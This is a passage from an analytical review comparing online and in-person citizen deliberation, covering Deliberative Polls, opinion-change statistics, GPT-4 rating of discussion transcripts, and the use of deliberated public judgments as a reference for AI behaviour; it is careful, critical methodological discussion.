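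No published experiment, including those from 2024 to 2026, appears to have randomly assigned hundreds of people to discuss the same question live or asynchronously, with or without an AI mediator, and then compared how their opinions changed.

Such a trial would also have to deal with unequal participation. Suppose both formats shift participants' views by an average of 0.4 standard deviations, but 90 per cent of those assigned to the live discussion take part and only 50 per cent of those assigned to the asynchronous one do. Among everyone assigned, the average effects would be 0.36 and 0.20, so the live format would look almost twice as effective. That difference matters to an organizer, who has to pay for invitations that people ignore. A researcher who wants to know whether the two formats lead people to the same judgments would have to compare only those who took part, but people willing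 to return to a forum for a week may differ from those willing to give up one evening.

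## Online deliberation compared with no deliberation or information alone

The organizers of several large online deliberations surveyed a control group and held no in-person event alongside them. This comparison can show that an online event changed opinions, but not whether it changed them as much as an in-person meeting would have.

Suppose support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 0 to 10, rises from 5.0 to 6.0 among people who deliberate online and from 5.0 to 5.3 in the control group. If the deliberators' support would also have risen by 0.3 points without the event, the event raised it by 0.7 points. We can't tell from this comparison whether an in-person event on the same question would have raised it by 0.7 points or by 2.

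### A national poll on climate policy

In September 2021, 962 Americans spent a weekend discussing climate and energy policy on the Stanford platform, in 104 small groups with automated moderation. The event, America in One Room: Climate and Energy, was the largest Deliberative Poll up to that time. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants from its standing panel, along with a separate control group of 661 people. The control group answered essentially the same questionnaire in early August and late September but did not deliberate.

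The participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many of these questions, support among Republicans rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

The researchers then examined the 27 questions that most divided the parties, where at least 15 per cent of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other. Participants' opinions changed significantly more than the control group's on 22 of these questions. The parties also moved closer together, mainly because Republicans moved towards Democrats. The researchers call this depolarization, which they define as a shrinking gap between the parties' averages,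 even if only one party moves.

The figure of 66 includes any effect of the news or of answering the same questions twice, while the figure of 22 excludes effects that were the same in both groups. Those effects were probably small, because the control group's average score on the 27 questions hardly changed.

Using two separate samples is a weaker design than recruiting people for the event and then randomly choosing who attends. The researchers weighted the samples to make them comparable, but, as in Finland, weighting can't correct for participants' unusual willingness to spend a weekend discussing policy. Such people seem unlikely to have changed their minds so much in seven weeks without the event, so it probably did change their opinions. Their willingness gives more reason to doubt that the whole public would have changed in the same way.

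With samples this large, even small effects are statistically significant. Under the first set of assumptions used for the Finnish trial, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between participants and controls is about plus or minus 0.27 points. The in-person groups in Finland moved by 1.0 to 1.8 points on a scale of the same length. An online event with an effect a third as large would differ significantly from its control group on most questions.

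The researchers also compare the event with their in-person America in One Room poll of 2019 and conclude that the platform can produce similar depolarization. The in-person poll covered five policy areas, and the researchers measured party division there with 26 questions. They chose those questions by a stricter rule, which also required at least half of each party to start on opposite sides. Only nine of the climate questions met that rule, so they relaxed it and used 27. They report that the nine questions showed the same pattern with more noise.

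The two polls therefore differed in topic, year and measure of division as well as format. They are good evidence that an event in either format can bring the parties closer together, but they can't show which format does so more. A further poll in June 2023, documented in the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*, covered reforms to elections and the Supreme Court. It was again held only online, with a control group and a follow-up survey.

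### Voting a year later

In October 2022, shortly before the congressional elections, the researchers surveyed both groups again. They asked how important climate change was to each person's vote and which party should control Congress.

Among people who had deliberated, those who considered climate more important were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress. The control group showed hardly any such connection, after adjustment for party, earlier climate views and other characteristics. Among people who rated climate as most important, deliberators were 10 per cent more likely than controls to favour the Democrats, while among those who considered it unimportant, they were 23 per cent less likely. The researchers conclude that deliberation made people vote more in line with their policy priorities. They found no similar difference between the groups for crime or democracy, which the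 event had not covered.

This evidence is limited because people rated the importance of climate after the event, which may have affected their ratings. Suppose the weekend led committed Democrats, but nobody else, to give climate the top rating. The deliberators who gave that rating would then include more committed Democrats than the controls who did. Climate would seem more strongly connected with party preference, even if nobody's party preference had changed. Adjusting for party and earlier opinions reduces this problem but may not remove it.

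The researchers also tried to trace the effect through participants' worry, beliefs and knowledge about climate change. They found an indirect effect on how much climate mattered to people's votes through five of six measures, but an indirect effect on which party people wanted in control through only three. This analysis assumes that nothing else affected both the intermediate step and the outcome. A flood in someone's town could violate that assumption by making them both more worried and more likely to vote on climate.

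Participation alone did not strongly affect which party people preferred, and the survey did not record how they voted. The evidence that participants kept thinking about climate for a year is therefore better than the evidence that the weekend changed votes.

### Whether people move together or change places

An average can rise because everyone shifts a little or because a few people change their minds completely. To tell these apart, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure "opinion mixing", the extent to which people change places relative to each other. They use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of participants:

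τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

τ is 1 if everyone keeps their place, 0 if half the pairs swap places, and −1 if the whole order reverses. The table shows three ways four people's support for a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 10, could change.

| Participant | Before | Everyone rises by 1 | Everyone moves towards the middle | Some change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
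| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cem | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Dee | 9 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| **Average** | **5** | **6** | **5** | **5** |
| **τ** | | **1** | **1** | **0.33** |

Four people make six pairs. In the last column, Ana has overtaken Ben and Cem, and the other four pairs are in the same order as before, so τ is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. The last two columns contain the same four numbers, so no measure based on the average or spread of opinions could distinguish them.

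The difference matters because a uniform shift is predictable. If everyone rises by one point, a pollster could work out each person's considered opinion by adding one to their first answer, without holding another event. This fails if people change places, as when Ana went from strongest opponent to supporter and Cem went the other way. Changing places also suggests that individuals reconsidered the question instead of all drifting towards the middle, though careless answers would reorder people too.

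Goyal and colleagues analysed two international polls run with Meta on the Stanford platform. The 2022 poll, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants in four countries. The control groups, of 6,101 and 1,094 people, answered the same surveys but received no briefing.

The table gives the median τ across the survey questions. The share of pairs that changed order is calculated from this median as (1 − τ)/2.

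| Poll | τ, control | τ, deliberators | Pairs reversed, control | Pairs reversed, deliberators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.296 | 0.248 | 35% | 38% |
| 2023 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 31% | 34% |

On 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, the deliberators had a lower τ than people who had only answered a survey twice. Most of the mixing, which Goyal and colleagues describe as substantial, also occurred in the survey-only group. Deliberation added two or three reversed pairs in every hundred.

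The consistency across questions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistical test treats each question as independent evidence even though the same people answered all of them. If deliberators were tired after several sessions and filled in the second survey carelessly, their τ would be lower on almost every question.

These control groups also help to show whether deliberation brings people closer together. The results differed between 2022 and 2023, so there is no general rule. In the 2022 poll, the variance of answers, a measure of how much people disagreed, typically fell by 4.0 per cent among deliberators and by 6.8 per cent among controls, so the deliberators converged less. Disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions among deliberators and on only two among controls. In 2023 the deliberators converged more than the controls, by 9.3 per cent compared with 5.8.

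Deliberation also helped people form opinions. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 per cent among deliberators and from 9.4 to 7.6 per cent among controls. The calculation of τ excludes these answers, so it misses people who formed an opinion during the event.

### How much conversation adds to reading

Deliberators in the American and Meta polls read a briefing, heard experts and talked to each other, while the control groups did none of these things. Reading the briefing could therefore account for much of the difference between the groups.

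Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia. Jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer argue that much of deliberation is private reflection, which people can do before anyone speaks. However, the information came first, so it may have changed the minds that were easiest to change before the discussion began. The study also had no control group, and people who expect to discuss a subject may read about it more carefully than people who don't.

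Comparing deliberators with people who receive only information avoids the problem of order. In *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (2012), and later in *Does talking matter?*, O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter used this approach to study a citizens' assembly. They call it a quasi-experiment, meaning that researchers do not fully control who receives which treatment, so self-selection may again affect the results.

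In autumn 2020, researchers in Germany ran a randomized online experiment on whether foreigners who had lived in the country for at least five years should be allowed to vote in national elections. They used the answers of 286 German citizens, whom they had divided into three groups:

- **Reading and replying.** Participants read three arguments for and three against, then saw two of them again as forum comments and wrote a response.
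- **Reading only.** Participants read the same six arguments.
- **Control.** Participants read a general text about voting rights in Germany.

Average support before the experiment was 41.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the simplest analysis, opinion change did not differ significantly between the groups. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and views on national identity, people who had read and replied were about 5 points less supportive than the control group. In a model that allowed the effect to depend on starting opinion, both the people who had read and replied and those who had only read were significantly less supportive than the control group. Among people who started below 50, 37 per cent of those who replied became more negative, compared with 24 per cent of the control group.

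These results are fragile because the experiment was small. With about 95 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.41 standard deviations, or about 8 points if individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Adjusting for other characteristics would lower this threshold somewhat. More than a third of the roughly 450 recruits also dropped out or gave unusable answers.

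The experiment provides clearer evidence about reasoning. People who read and replied listed on average about half an argument more than the control group, and also more than people who only read. Both groups that read the arguments scored higher than the control group on integrative complexity, a measure of how far people recognize several viewpoints and connect them. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other on this measure, so reading was enough to produce most of the improvement.

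The researchers wrote the forum comments and presented them as coming from other participants, and nobody answered what people wrote. This made the treatment the same for everyone and removed social pressure, but also removed the exchange that makes discussion different from a writing exercise. A British follow-up adds live text chat between real participants. Half the participants receive information, and within each half people either write nothing, reply to scripted comments or chat. Comparing those who chat with those who reply to scripted comments, among people given the same information, would isolate the effect of having someone answer back. The researchers have presented this design, but their summary gives no results.

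The writing task people are given after reading the information can also matter. In two larger experiments about COVID-19 in 2021, with 2,132 people in Germany and 2,134 in Austria, some participants received balanced arguments and then had to answer an opposing view, combine the two sides, or comment freely. Answering an opposing view or commenting freely produced more thorough justifications, while combining the two sides produced more constructive proposals. In Austria, where the question was compulsory vaccination and opinion was highly polarized, only commenting freely changed opinions. Participants in both experiments had no real discussion partner either.

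### An experiment with a real discussion

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of what discussing an issue with others adds to considering it alone. In 2017, the researchers worked with two US senators, from Idaho and North Carolina, whose constituents considered immigration reform. They randomly assigned people to three groups and analysed the 402 who completed the final survey. Of these, 198 had taken part in moderated text chats of two to nine people. Another 102 had worked alone through the same videos, policy choices and trade-offs, on screens they could not skip. The remaining 102, the control group, had access to the same information but could skip it.

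The researchers combined 41 survey questions into nine outcomes. The table gives selected effects compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Working alone | Text chat | Difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine outcomes | 3.3 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Attitude to the session | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Feeling that one's mind had changed | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 | Yes |
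| Correct answers about the issue | 7 | 4 | No |

Working alone produced more than half of the overall benefit of the chat. The chat groups did better mainly in how people felt about the session and the issue, and they did not learn more. The outcome about changed minds combines eight questions in which people judged, for example, whether they had learned something, become less confused or gained respect for the other side. Someone could answer yes to all of these without changing their position on immigration, so the outcome does not measure opinion change in the sense used here.

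The presence of other people may not fully explain the chat's advantage. The sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while people in the other two groups needed only 10 to 20 minutes. Chat participants also had to turn up at a fixed time, and 32 of them left without completing the survey. Minozzi and colleagues used weights to balance the groups on measured characteristics, but those who stayed may have been keener in ways the weights could not adjust for.

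The Deliberative Poll on an airport and tax sharing also showed that discussion itself had an effect, but it took place in person, so the result may not apply to text chat.

### Why the answer matters for format

If information does most of the work, the choice of format should matter less, because organizers can give everyone the same booklet and videos. Suppose an in-person event moves opinion by 1.2 points, and that conversation has half as much effect online as in person:

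| | Information | Conversation in person | Conversation online | Total in person | Total online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly information | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Mostly conversation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

Moving online would lose an eighth of the effect if information does most of the work, but more than a third if conversation does.

The Finnish trial's results on knowledge fit this reasoning, but some of its results on opinion do not. Agreement with moderating fuel prices fell by 1.8 points in the hotel and by 0.4 on the platform with automated moderation. Everyone received the same information. If it had caused more than half of the fall in the hotel, it should also have lowered agreement on the platform by more than 0.9 points, and discussion there would have had to reverse more than half of that effect. It seems more likely that conversation contributed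 a lot to the change in the hotel, or that people there paid more attention to the information.

In the Community Forum, too, the effect of discussion varied by format. Opinions on whether medical evidence should come before preferences shifted more in the long in-person panels than among people who only read, but opinions in the audio groups did not. The panels' longer hours and live experts may explain this difference better than meeting in person does.

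The effect of information may also vary by format, because people have to read it first. In the experiment on immigration, people who could not skip the material scored 7 points higher on the quiz than people who could. A participant who has travelled to a hotel and expects to discuss a booklet with nine strangers may study it more closely than someone at home, who might only glance at it.

If reading alone led people to the same judgments as deliberation, an organizer could replace the meeting with a survey that makes participants work through a briefing, which would be cheaper than any video call. The results would not be deliberated judgments in the sense used here, because participants would not have exchanged reasons.

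## What transcripts show about reasoning in each format

Surveys record how far people's opinions moved but not what people said to each other, so researchers also rate the statements in transcripts. Their results suggest that live text chat cuts disagreements short and opinions in online groups change more when speakers support their claims. None of the transcript studies described here compares video calls with in-person meetings.

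### How researchers rate a statement

Coders usually treat each speaking turn as one statement and rate it against written definitions. One well-known set is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues designed in 2003 for parliamentary debates. Its justification scale has four levels, from no reason to at least two complete reasons.

Language models can apply such definitions too. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 5, its agreement that a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". They call this justification, but an example is not the same as a reason. The table shows both scales applied to an invented statement about the speed limit outside a school. The scores in the last column are guesses at what a careful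 rater would give.

| Statement | Level on the index | Examples or anecdotes (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| "The limit should be 20." | None | 1 |
| "The limit should be 20. Children cross there." | Inferior: a reason, but no explanation of how it supports the claim | 2 |
| "The limit should be 20. Children cross there, and a driver doing 20 can stop if one runs out." | Qualified: one complete reason | 2 |
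| The same, plus "And if the road felt safer, more parents would let their children walk, so there'd be less traffic." | Sophisticated: two complete reasons | 2 |
| "The limit should be 20. A car hit my neighbour's son there last spring." | Inferior: an illustration only | 5 |

The story about the neighbour's son scores near the bottom of one scale and at the top of the other, so two studies that report "justification quality" can be measuring different things.

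Gelauff and colleagues had eight research assistants rate 30 statements from video discussions. The assistants agreed moderately well on justification and on whether a statement built on earlier ones, but only weakly on whether it was novel and whether it would improve the discussion that followed.

To test GPT-4, the researchers measured how close its ratings came to the average human rating, excluding the raters it was being compared with. GPT-4 came closer than single raters did. Pairs of raters did better than GPT-4 on justification but worse on the other three questions, and groups of three did better on all four. GPT-4 can thus replace one research assistant but not a small team. Gelauff and colleagues also warn that instructions written for one model may not work with later ones.

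GPT-4 rated justification lower than people did, with an average score of 2.50 compared with 3.14. This matters little when researchers compare two video events, because the bias should affect both. But it could distort a comparison of formats if the gap were larger for short typed messages than for long spoken turns, and a test on 30 spoken statements can't rule that out.

The ratings have helped to evaluate the private prompts that the Stanford platform's automated moderator sends to silent participants. The software skipped about 15 per cent of these prompts at random. Participants asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.5 per cent of the prompts it sent, compared with 6.4 per cent of those it skipped. Their contributions received almost the same ratings in both cases, so the prompts drew more people into the discussion without noticeably lowering its quality. This comparison does not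 show whether a human moderator would have drawn out better contributions.

### Disagreement in chat and in person

In *Context and Medium Matter* (2015), Stromer-Galley, Bryant and Bimber randomly assigned 70 students at a US university to ten groups of seven. Five groups talked around a table, and five used live text chat in a computer lab. All the students read short briefings on clean air policy and police searches, then discussed both topics for 93 minutes on average, without having to reach a decision.

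The researchers classed a disagreement as polite if the speaker softened it ("I agree, but…") and as bold if not ("No", "You're wrong"). The chat groups disagreed less often and less boldly, and dropped their disagreements sooner. Two of the in-person groups produced 40 and 18 bold disagreements, while no chat group produced more than 14. But the chat groups swore more and came closer to personal attacks, which may help explain why the students in Min's experiment rated chat as less respectful.

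Stromer-Galley and colleagues think the main cause was the difficulty of following a chat in which several people type at once. One student wrote "I don't think that's true", which could have answered any of three messages, and nobody asked which he meant. Another, who had been arguing against searching passengers, complained that there were too many questions at once and lost track of his argument. Two chat groups voted to find out what their members thought. One of them spent 28 per cent of its turns on votes and hardly discussed the differences the votes revealed.

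The sample is too small to settle the question. The researchers lost some recordings and a transcript, so they analysed only four groups in each format, including one in-person group for which they had only half the discussion. If format made no difference, the two groups with the most bold disagreements would both be in-person about one time in five (4/8 × 3/7 ≈ 0.21). A single argumentative member can also account for much of a group's total. The researchers report no statistical tests and call their conclusions tentative. They sometimes found it hard to tell whether people in the chat were disagreeing, so they may have missed some disagreements there.

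If chat does suppress disagreement, it could also reduce opinion change. People have less reason to reconsider a view that nobody challenges, and someone whose objection is ignored gets no chance to explain it. Stromer-Galley and colleagues did not analyse opinion change, so their experiment did not test this.

Another experiment gives partial support. In *Online Social Regulation*, Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes had 32 groups of three discuss controversial topics both by text chat and in person. A fourth member, secretly working with the researchers, argued for a right-wing opinion that stood out from the rest. People responded to each other less in the chat and felt that the others were ignoring them. But they expressed themselves less ambiguously there, which fits poorly with the finding that chat makes disagreement less bold. Since the researchers planted a dissenter in every group, the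 experiment can't show how often disagreement would have arisen without one.

These problems should be smaller on a video call, where people speak one at a time and it is usually clear whom they are answering. But a speaking queue can also interrupt an argument. On the Stanford platform, a participant with four people ahead of them may wait three minutes to answer an objection, and by then the group may be discussing something else.

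### Whether opinions follow reasons

*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analysed an online Deliberative Poll from January 2004 on issues in the US presidential primaries. The analysis covers 264 people in 15 groups, who talked over an audio link for five one-hour sessions with a human moderator. Three coders rated the justification in each statement on the four-level index and recorded whether the speaker was addressing a particular participant or the whole group. Their agreement was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

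| Justification | Addressed to one participant (821 statements) | Addressed to the group (1,511 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 31% |
| Inferior | 15% | 28% |
| Qualified | 65% | 40% |
| Sophisticated | 9% | 1% |

So people gave more and better reasons when answering someone in particular. For four issues, Westwood counted the justified statements each participant received directly from peers more liberal or more conservative than they were. Each statement from a more liberal peer was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Each statement from a more conservative peer was associated with a shift of 0.06 to 0.10 points in the conservative direction on three issues, and with no clear shift on the fourth. Knowledge gains did not predict opinion change on any of the four issues.

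Westwood concludes that persuasion "drives most opinion change", but the evidence is correlational. The counts leave out unjustified statements and combine the three levels of justification, because some levels were too rare to analyse separately. The counts also can't show whether people responded to the reasons or to the personal attention.

Differences in starting opinions are another possible explanation. Someone whose first answer happened to be unusually conservative would have more peers to their left and would probably receive more statements from them. Their second answer would tend to be less conservative even without those statements, because extreme answers generally become more moderate when people repeat a survey. Westwood's model adjusts for party and for a person's distance from the middle of the group, but not for which side of the middle they started on.

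Goyal and colleagues also linked transcripts to surveys, on a larger scale. Their data come from Shaping Our Future, a 2021 event on the Stanford platform where 617 people in 116 groups discussed political reforms, climate and the economy. They used GPT-4 to rate 6,232 statements for novelty and for justification, meaning examples and anecdotes, and a newer version of the model to classify each statement as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2).

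Groups moved in the direction of what their members said. If average support in one discussion was a point higher than in another, opinion of the proposal shifted by a further 1.60 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This link was stronger in groups with higher ratings for justification:

shift per point of expressed support ≈ 1.60 + 0.47 × J,

where J is how far the group's average justification rating was above the overall average. Suppose two groups speak half a point more favourably about a proposal than a neutral group does. If one has average justification, its opinion should rise by about 0.80 points more than the neutral group's. If the other's justification is one point higher, the figure is about 1.04. Novelty did not significantly strengthen or weaken the link.

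The pattern also appeared among people who had said nothing about the proposal, who made up 28 per cent of a group on average. This helps to rule out the explanation that speakers had already changed their minds and were merely announcing it. Silent members may still have conformed to the majority, but conformity alone would not explain why justification made a difference.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that people selectively adopt "well-reasoned arguments". Given what GPT-4 was rating, a safer conclusion is that opinions followed the discussion more closely in groups that used more examples and anecdotes. This is plausible, and they cite a Japanese study in which sharing personal experiences affected opinion change. A vivid story can be good evidence of how a policy affects people, but it can also mislead listeners if the case is untypical.

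The contrast between justification and novelty is uncertain. The estimate is 0.47 for justification (standard error 0.20) and −0.12 for novelty (standard error 0.29), a difference of 0.59. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.70 either way, so chance could explain it. The analysis also treats 460 discussions as separate observations, although each group contributed three or five of them. Accounting for this grouping might weaken the result for justification, whose p-value of 0.021 was not far from the usual 0.05 threshold.

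These results, like Westwood's, are correlational and concern only online groups. A briefing that one group found especially convincing could have led its members both to change their minds and to give more examples. Researchers could test whether giving reasons causes people to change their minds by randomly assigning some groups a moderator who asks every speaker for a reason.

### Opinion change in poor discussions

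An experiment in Geneva challenges the common assumption that opinion change is a sign of successful deliberation. For *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) brought together 122 students, 44 per cent of them foreign citizens. They discussed whether foreigners who had lived in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. The students met in person for about 75 minutes, with no briefing and no experts. The researchers randomly assigned them to 12 groups, four under each of three sets of instructions:

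- **Position first.** Participants began by stating and justifying a position.
- **Reflection first.** Participants discussed relevant values and facts for about 40 minutes before taking a position.
- **No position.** Participants began by introducing themselves, and the moderator asked them not to take a position at that stage.

In the table, an asterisk marks a change or effect that differs significantly from zero. A contribution counts as empty if it contains no proposal, relevant point or question and does not reframe the debate. The last row gives the extra change in a person's opinion for each point more favourable the rest of the group was at the start.

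| Measure | No position | Position first | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change (0–10 scale) | −1.37* | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Gross opinion change | 1.83* | 1.03* | 1.20* |
| Rise in knowledge score | 0.02 | 0.07* | 0.08* |
| Contributions with a relevant point | 81% | 91% | 81% |
| Empty contributions | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| Stated positions with a justification | 76% | 85% | 92% |
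| Effect of the group's starting opinion | 1.14* | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Opinions moved most in the groups that took no position at the start. Those groups also showed no measurable gain in knowledge and made many empty contributions, and their members' opinions depended heavily on what the other members had thought beforehand. The groups that took a position first had the best discussions by most of these measures and the least opinion change. Baccaro and colleagues see a possible trade-off between opinion change and good discussion.

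The reflection-first groups do not fit that trade-off neatly. They made about as many empty contributions as the no-position groups and no more relevant points, yet their average opinion hardly changed. The differences in how often people justified their positions were not statistically significant either. Baccaro and colleagues also raise the possibility that stable opinions in the position-first groups had little to do with good arguments, because people who have just defended a view in public may not want to back down. The instructions could therefore have affected the quality of discussion and the amount of opinion change separately.

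In the no-position groups, only 2 per cent of contributions explicitly argued for extending political rights, and 1 per cent argued against. This is evidence against the idea that members of groups with more initial supporters heard more arguments in favour and were convinced by them, rather than conforming. Facts that the coders did not count as arguments may still have swayed people. The estimates of group influence are also uncertain, because there were only four groups under each set of instructions.

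An anonymous reviewer suggested that people who change their minds easily may be more open, and might reach better judgments later. Baccaro and colleagues looked for signs of this in the recommendation forms that participants completed afterwards, alone or together. They counted the written remarks as a rough measure of reflection:

| | No position | Position first | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
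| Forms | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Remarks | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Remarks per form | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The researchers found no evidence that the no-position groups had been more reflective than the others. The no-position groups wrote more remarks than the position-first groups and as many per form as the reflection-first groups, but the position-first groups had better discussions than the no-position groups. A count of remarks is too crude to show which groups were more reflective, and a survey some weeks later would have been a better test.

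Baccaro and colleagues also find it troubling that the no-position groups became less favourable to foreigners' rights, contrary to what most political philosophers recommend. This shift would be evidence of poor deliberation only if we already knew which answer was right.

The Geneva students had no briefing, which is a better reason for caution. A Deliberative Poll supplies facts and opposing arguments that the students had to come up with themselves, so its participants may have less need to follow the group. Even so, the experiment shows that opinions can change a lot even when the discussion is poor. This is compatible with the results of Westwood and of Goyal and colleagues, since good reasons may persuade people when someone offers them, even if other influences change opinions when nobody does.

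We therefore can't use the size of an opinion shift to judge which format produces better reasoning. In the 2023 Finnish trial, opinions moved furthest among participants who met at the hotel. They may have heard better arguments, or they may have felt more pressure from people they were about to have dinner with, and the survey averages are consistent with either explanation.

### Missing comparisons of in-person and video groups

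To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to compare transcripts from people randomly assigned to meet in person or on video. The studies above leave at least three questions open:

- whether speakers justify their views equally well in both formats,
- whether they challenge each other as often and pursue disagreements for as long, and
- whether a well-justified statement changes opinions as much on a screen as across a table.

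Siu and Wakao's comparison of the two Japanese energy polls uses transcripts, but the polls differed in topic, year and participants. Goyal and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 groups at a European Deliberative Poll, in which statements backed by reasons produced more opinion change. Goyal and colleagues leave open whether their own findings would hold in person.

A randomized comparison would need many groups, because the members of a group share a single conversation. The Finnish trial had roughly 20 in-person groups and 24 with automated moderation. If researchers rated all of those discussions, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be

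2.8 × √(1/20 + 1/24) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations of the group averages.

Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 63 groups in each format, or 1,260 people in all if each group has ten members. Rating that many discussions by hand would be expensive, but GPT-4 could rate a 45-minute discussion for less than four dollars in 2024.

Researchers would also have to make the ratings comparable across formats. Coders should not know which format they are reading, so researchers would have to remove remarks such as "you're on mute". Automatic transcription may make more mistakes when ten people share a room than when each has a microphone. Gelauff and colleagues excluded statements of fewer than 100 characters because short ones are often unreliable. In a study of disagreement, that rule would exclude the clearest cases, such as "No, you're wrong".

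## Using deliberated judgments as a standard for AI models

A reflective reference is the set of deliberated judgments against which researchers score an AI model. A reference built from the 2023 Finnish trial would have differed by deliberation format. How much this matters depends partly on what we expect from a reference.

### Five tests for a reference

A good reference should pass five tests:

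- **Participants learned.** They know more about the question than they did before, and more than a control group that answered the same surveys.
- **Reasons moved them.** Arguments and evidence changed their opinions, rather than fatigue, politeness or a wish to fit in.
- **The sample stands for the population.** The people who took part resemble those who declined or dropped out, in their opinions as well as their age and education.
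- **Repeated groups agree.** A fresh sample from the same population, with the same briefing, would reach about the same opinions.
- **The judgment lasts.** Participants still hold it months later, unless the facts have changed.

Learning is the easiest of these to measure, but we can't use it to decide which format to trust. Knowledge rose by similar amounts in all three Finnish formats, yet average opinions on fuel prices ended almost two points apart.

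It is hardest to establish whether reasons changed people's opinions. Transcript studies have found that opinions follow justified statements, but this is only a correlation. The opinion mixing that Goyal and colleagues measure is another possible sign that reasons had an effect. But a good argument that persuades everyone would shift their opinions in parallel, so a lack of mixing doesn't show that people conformed.

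Deliberated judgments can change after the event because the effect of deliberating wears off or because new facts give people reason to think again. Surveying participants and a control group some months later helps to separate these causes. If both groups have moved by a similar amount, news is the likely cause. If only the participants have drifted back towards their first answers, the effect has probably faded. New facts make the original judgment out of date as a standard for AI models, though they don't discredit the deliberation that produced it.

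### Public forums on how AI should behave

In October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook, held a poll on generative AI that it called a Community Forum. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals. The questions included whether chatbots should tell users that they are bots and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots. Participants talked live on video under automated moderation. According to *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta released the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them.

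After the weekend, more participants in every country thought that AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States but by less than 4 in Brazil and Germany. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious than users, for example about letting chatbots be offensive, but the gap mostly narrowed.

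The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys. Chang and colleagues attribute this rise to the deliberations. If they are right, some participants may have changed their minds because they tried a chatbot, not because of what other participants said about chatbots.

The evidence doesn't fully support Chang and colleagues' claim that the results generalize to each country's population. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels, a third of whom expressed interest. The organizers randomly assigned the interested people to the forum or to a control group, but only 39 per cent of those invited to the forum took part, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the final survey. Because dropout differed so much, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are comparable.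 Both groups also consist of people who wanted to discuss chatbots for a weekend, and, as in Finland, weighting can't correct for this self-selection.

The forum comes closer to testing whether different groups reach the same conclusions when a deliberation is repeated. The organizers recruited the four national samples independently, and Chang and colleagues describe the event as four independent deliberations. All four samples became more positive about AI. But Germans and Brazilians may have good reasons to reach different conclusions, so a disagreement between them would not show that the method is unreliable.

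Questions about AI also go out of date quickly. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) explains that by October 2024 the technology had moved beyond chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks for a user, so the next forum discussed those. Another forum in November 2025 involved several companies and 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for risky medical or financial ones. They were more open to independent agents if users had to give final approval. If this forum used the Stanford platform, a fault at the time kept the software's prompts to silent participants from appearing.

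Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and the Collective Intelligence Project, used a different format. Tech Policy Press reports that the two organizations gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, a set of principles for AI. Participants contributed statements and voted on other people's at times of their own choosing. A vote against a statement shows disagreement but not the reason for it. By the definition used here, this is public input rather than deliberation, because voting does not require people to exchange reasons. The votes can show which principles are popular, but a researcher would need further evidence to treat those principles as considered judgments.

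### Who agrees to take part

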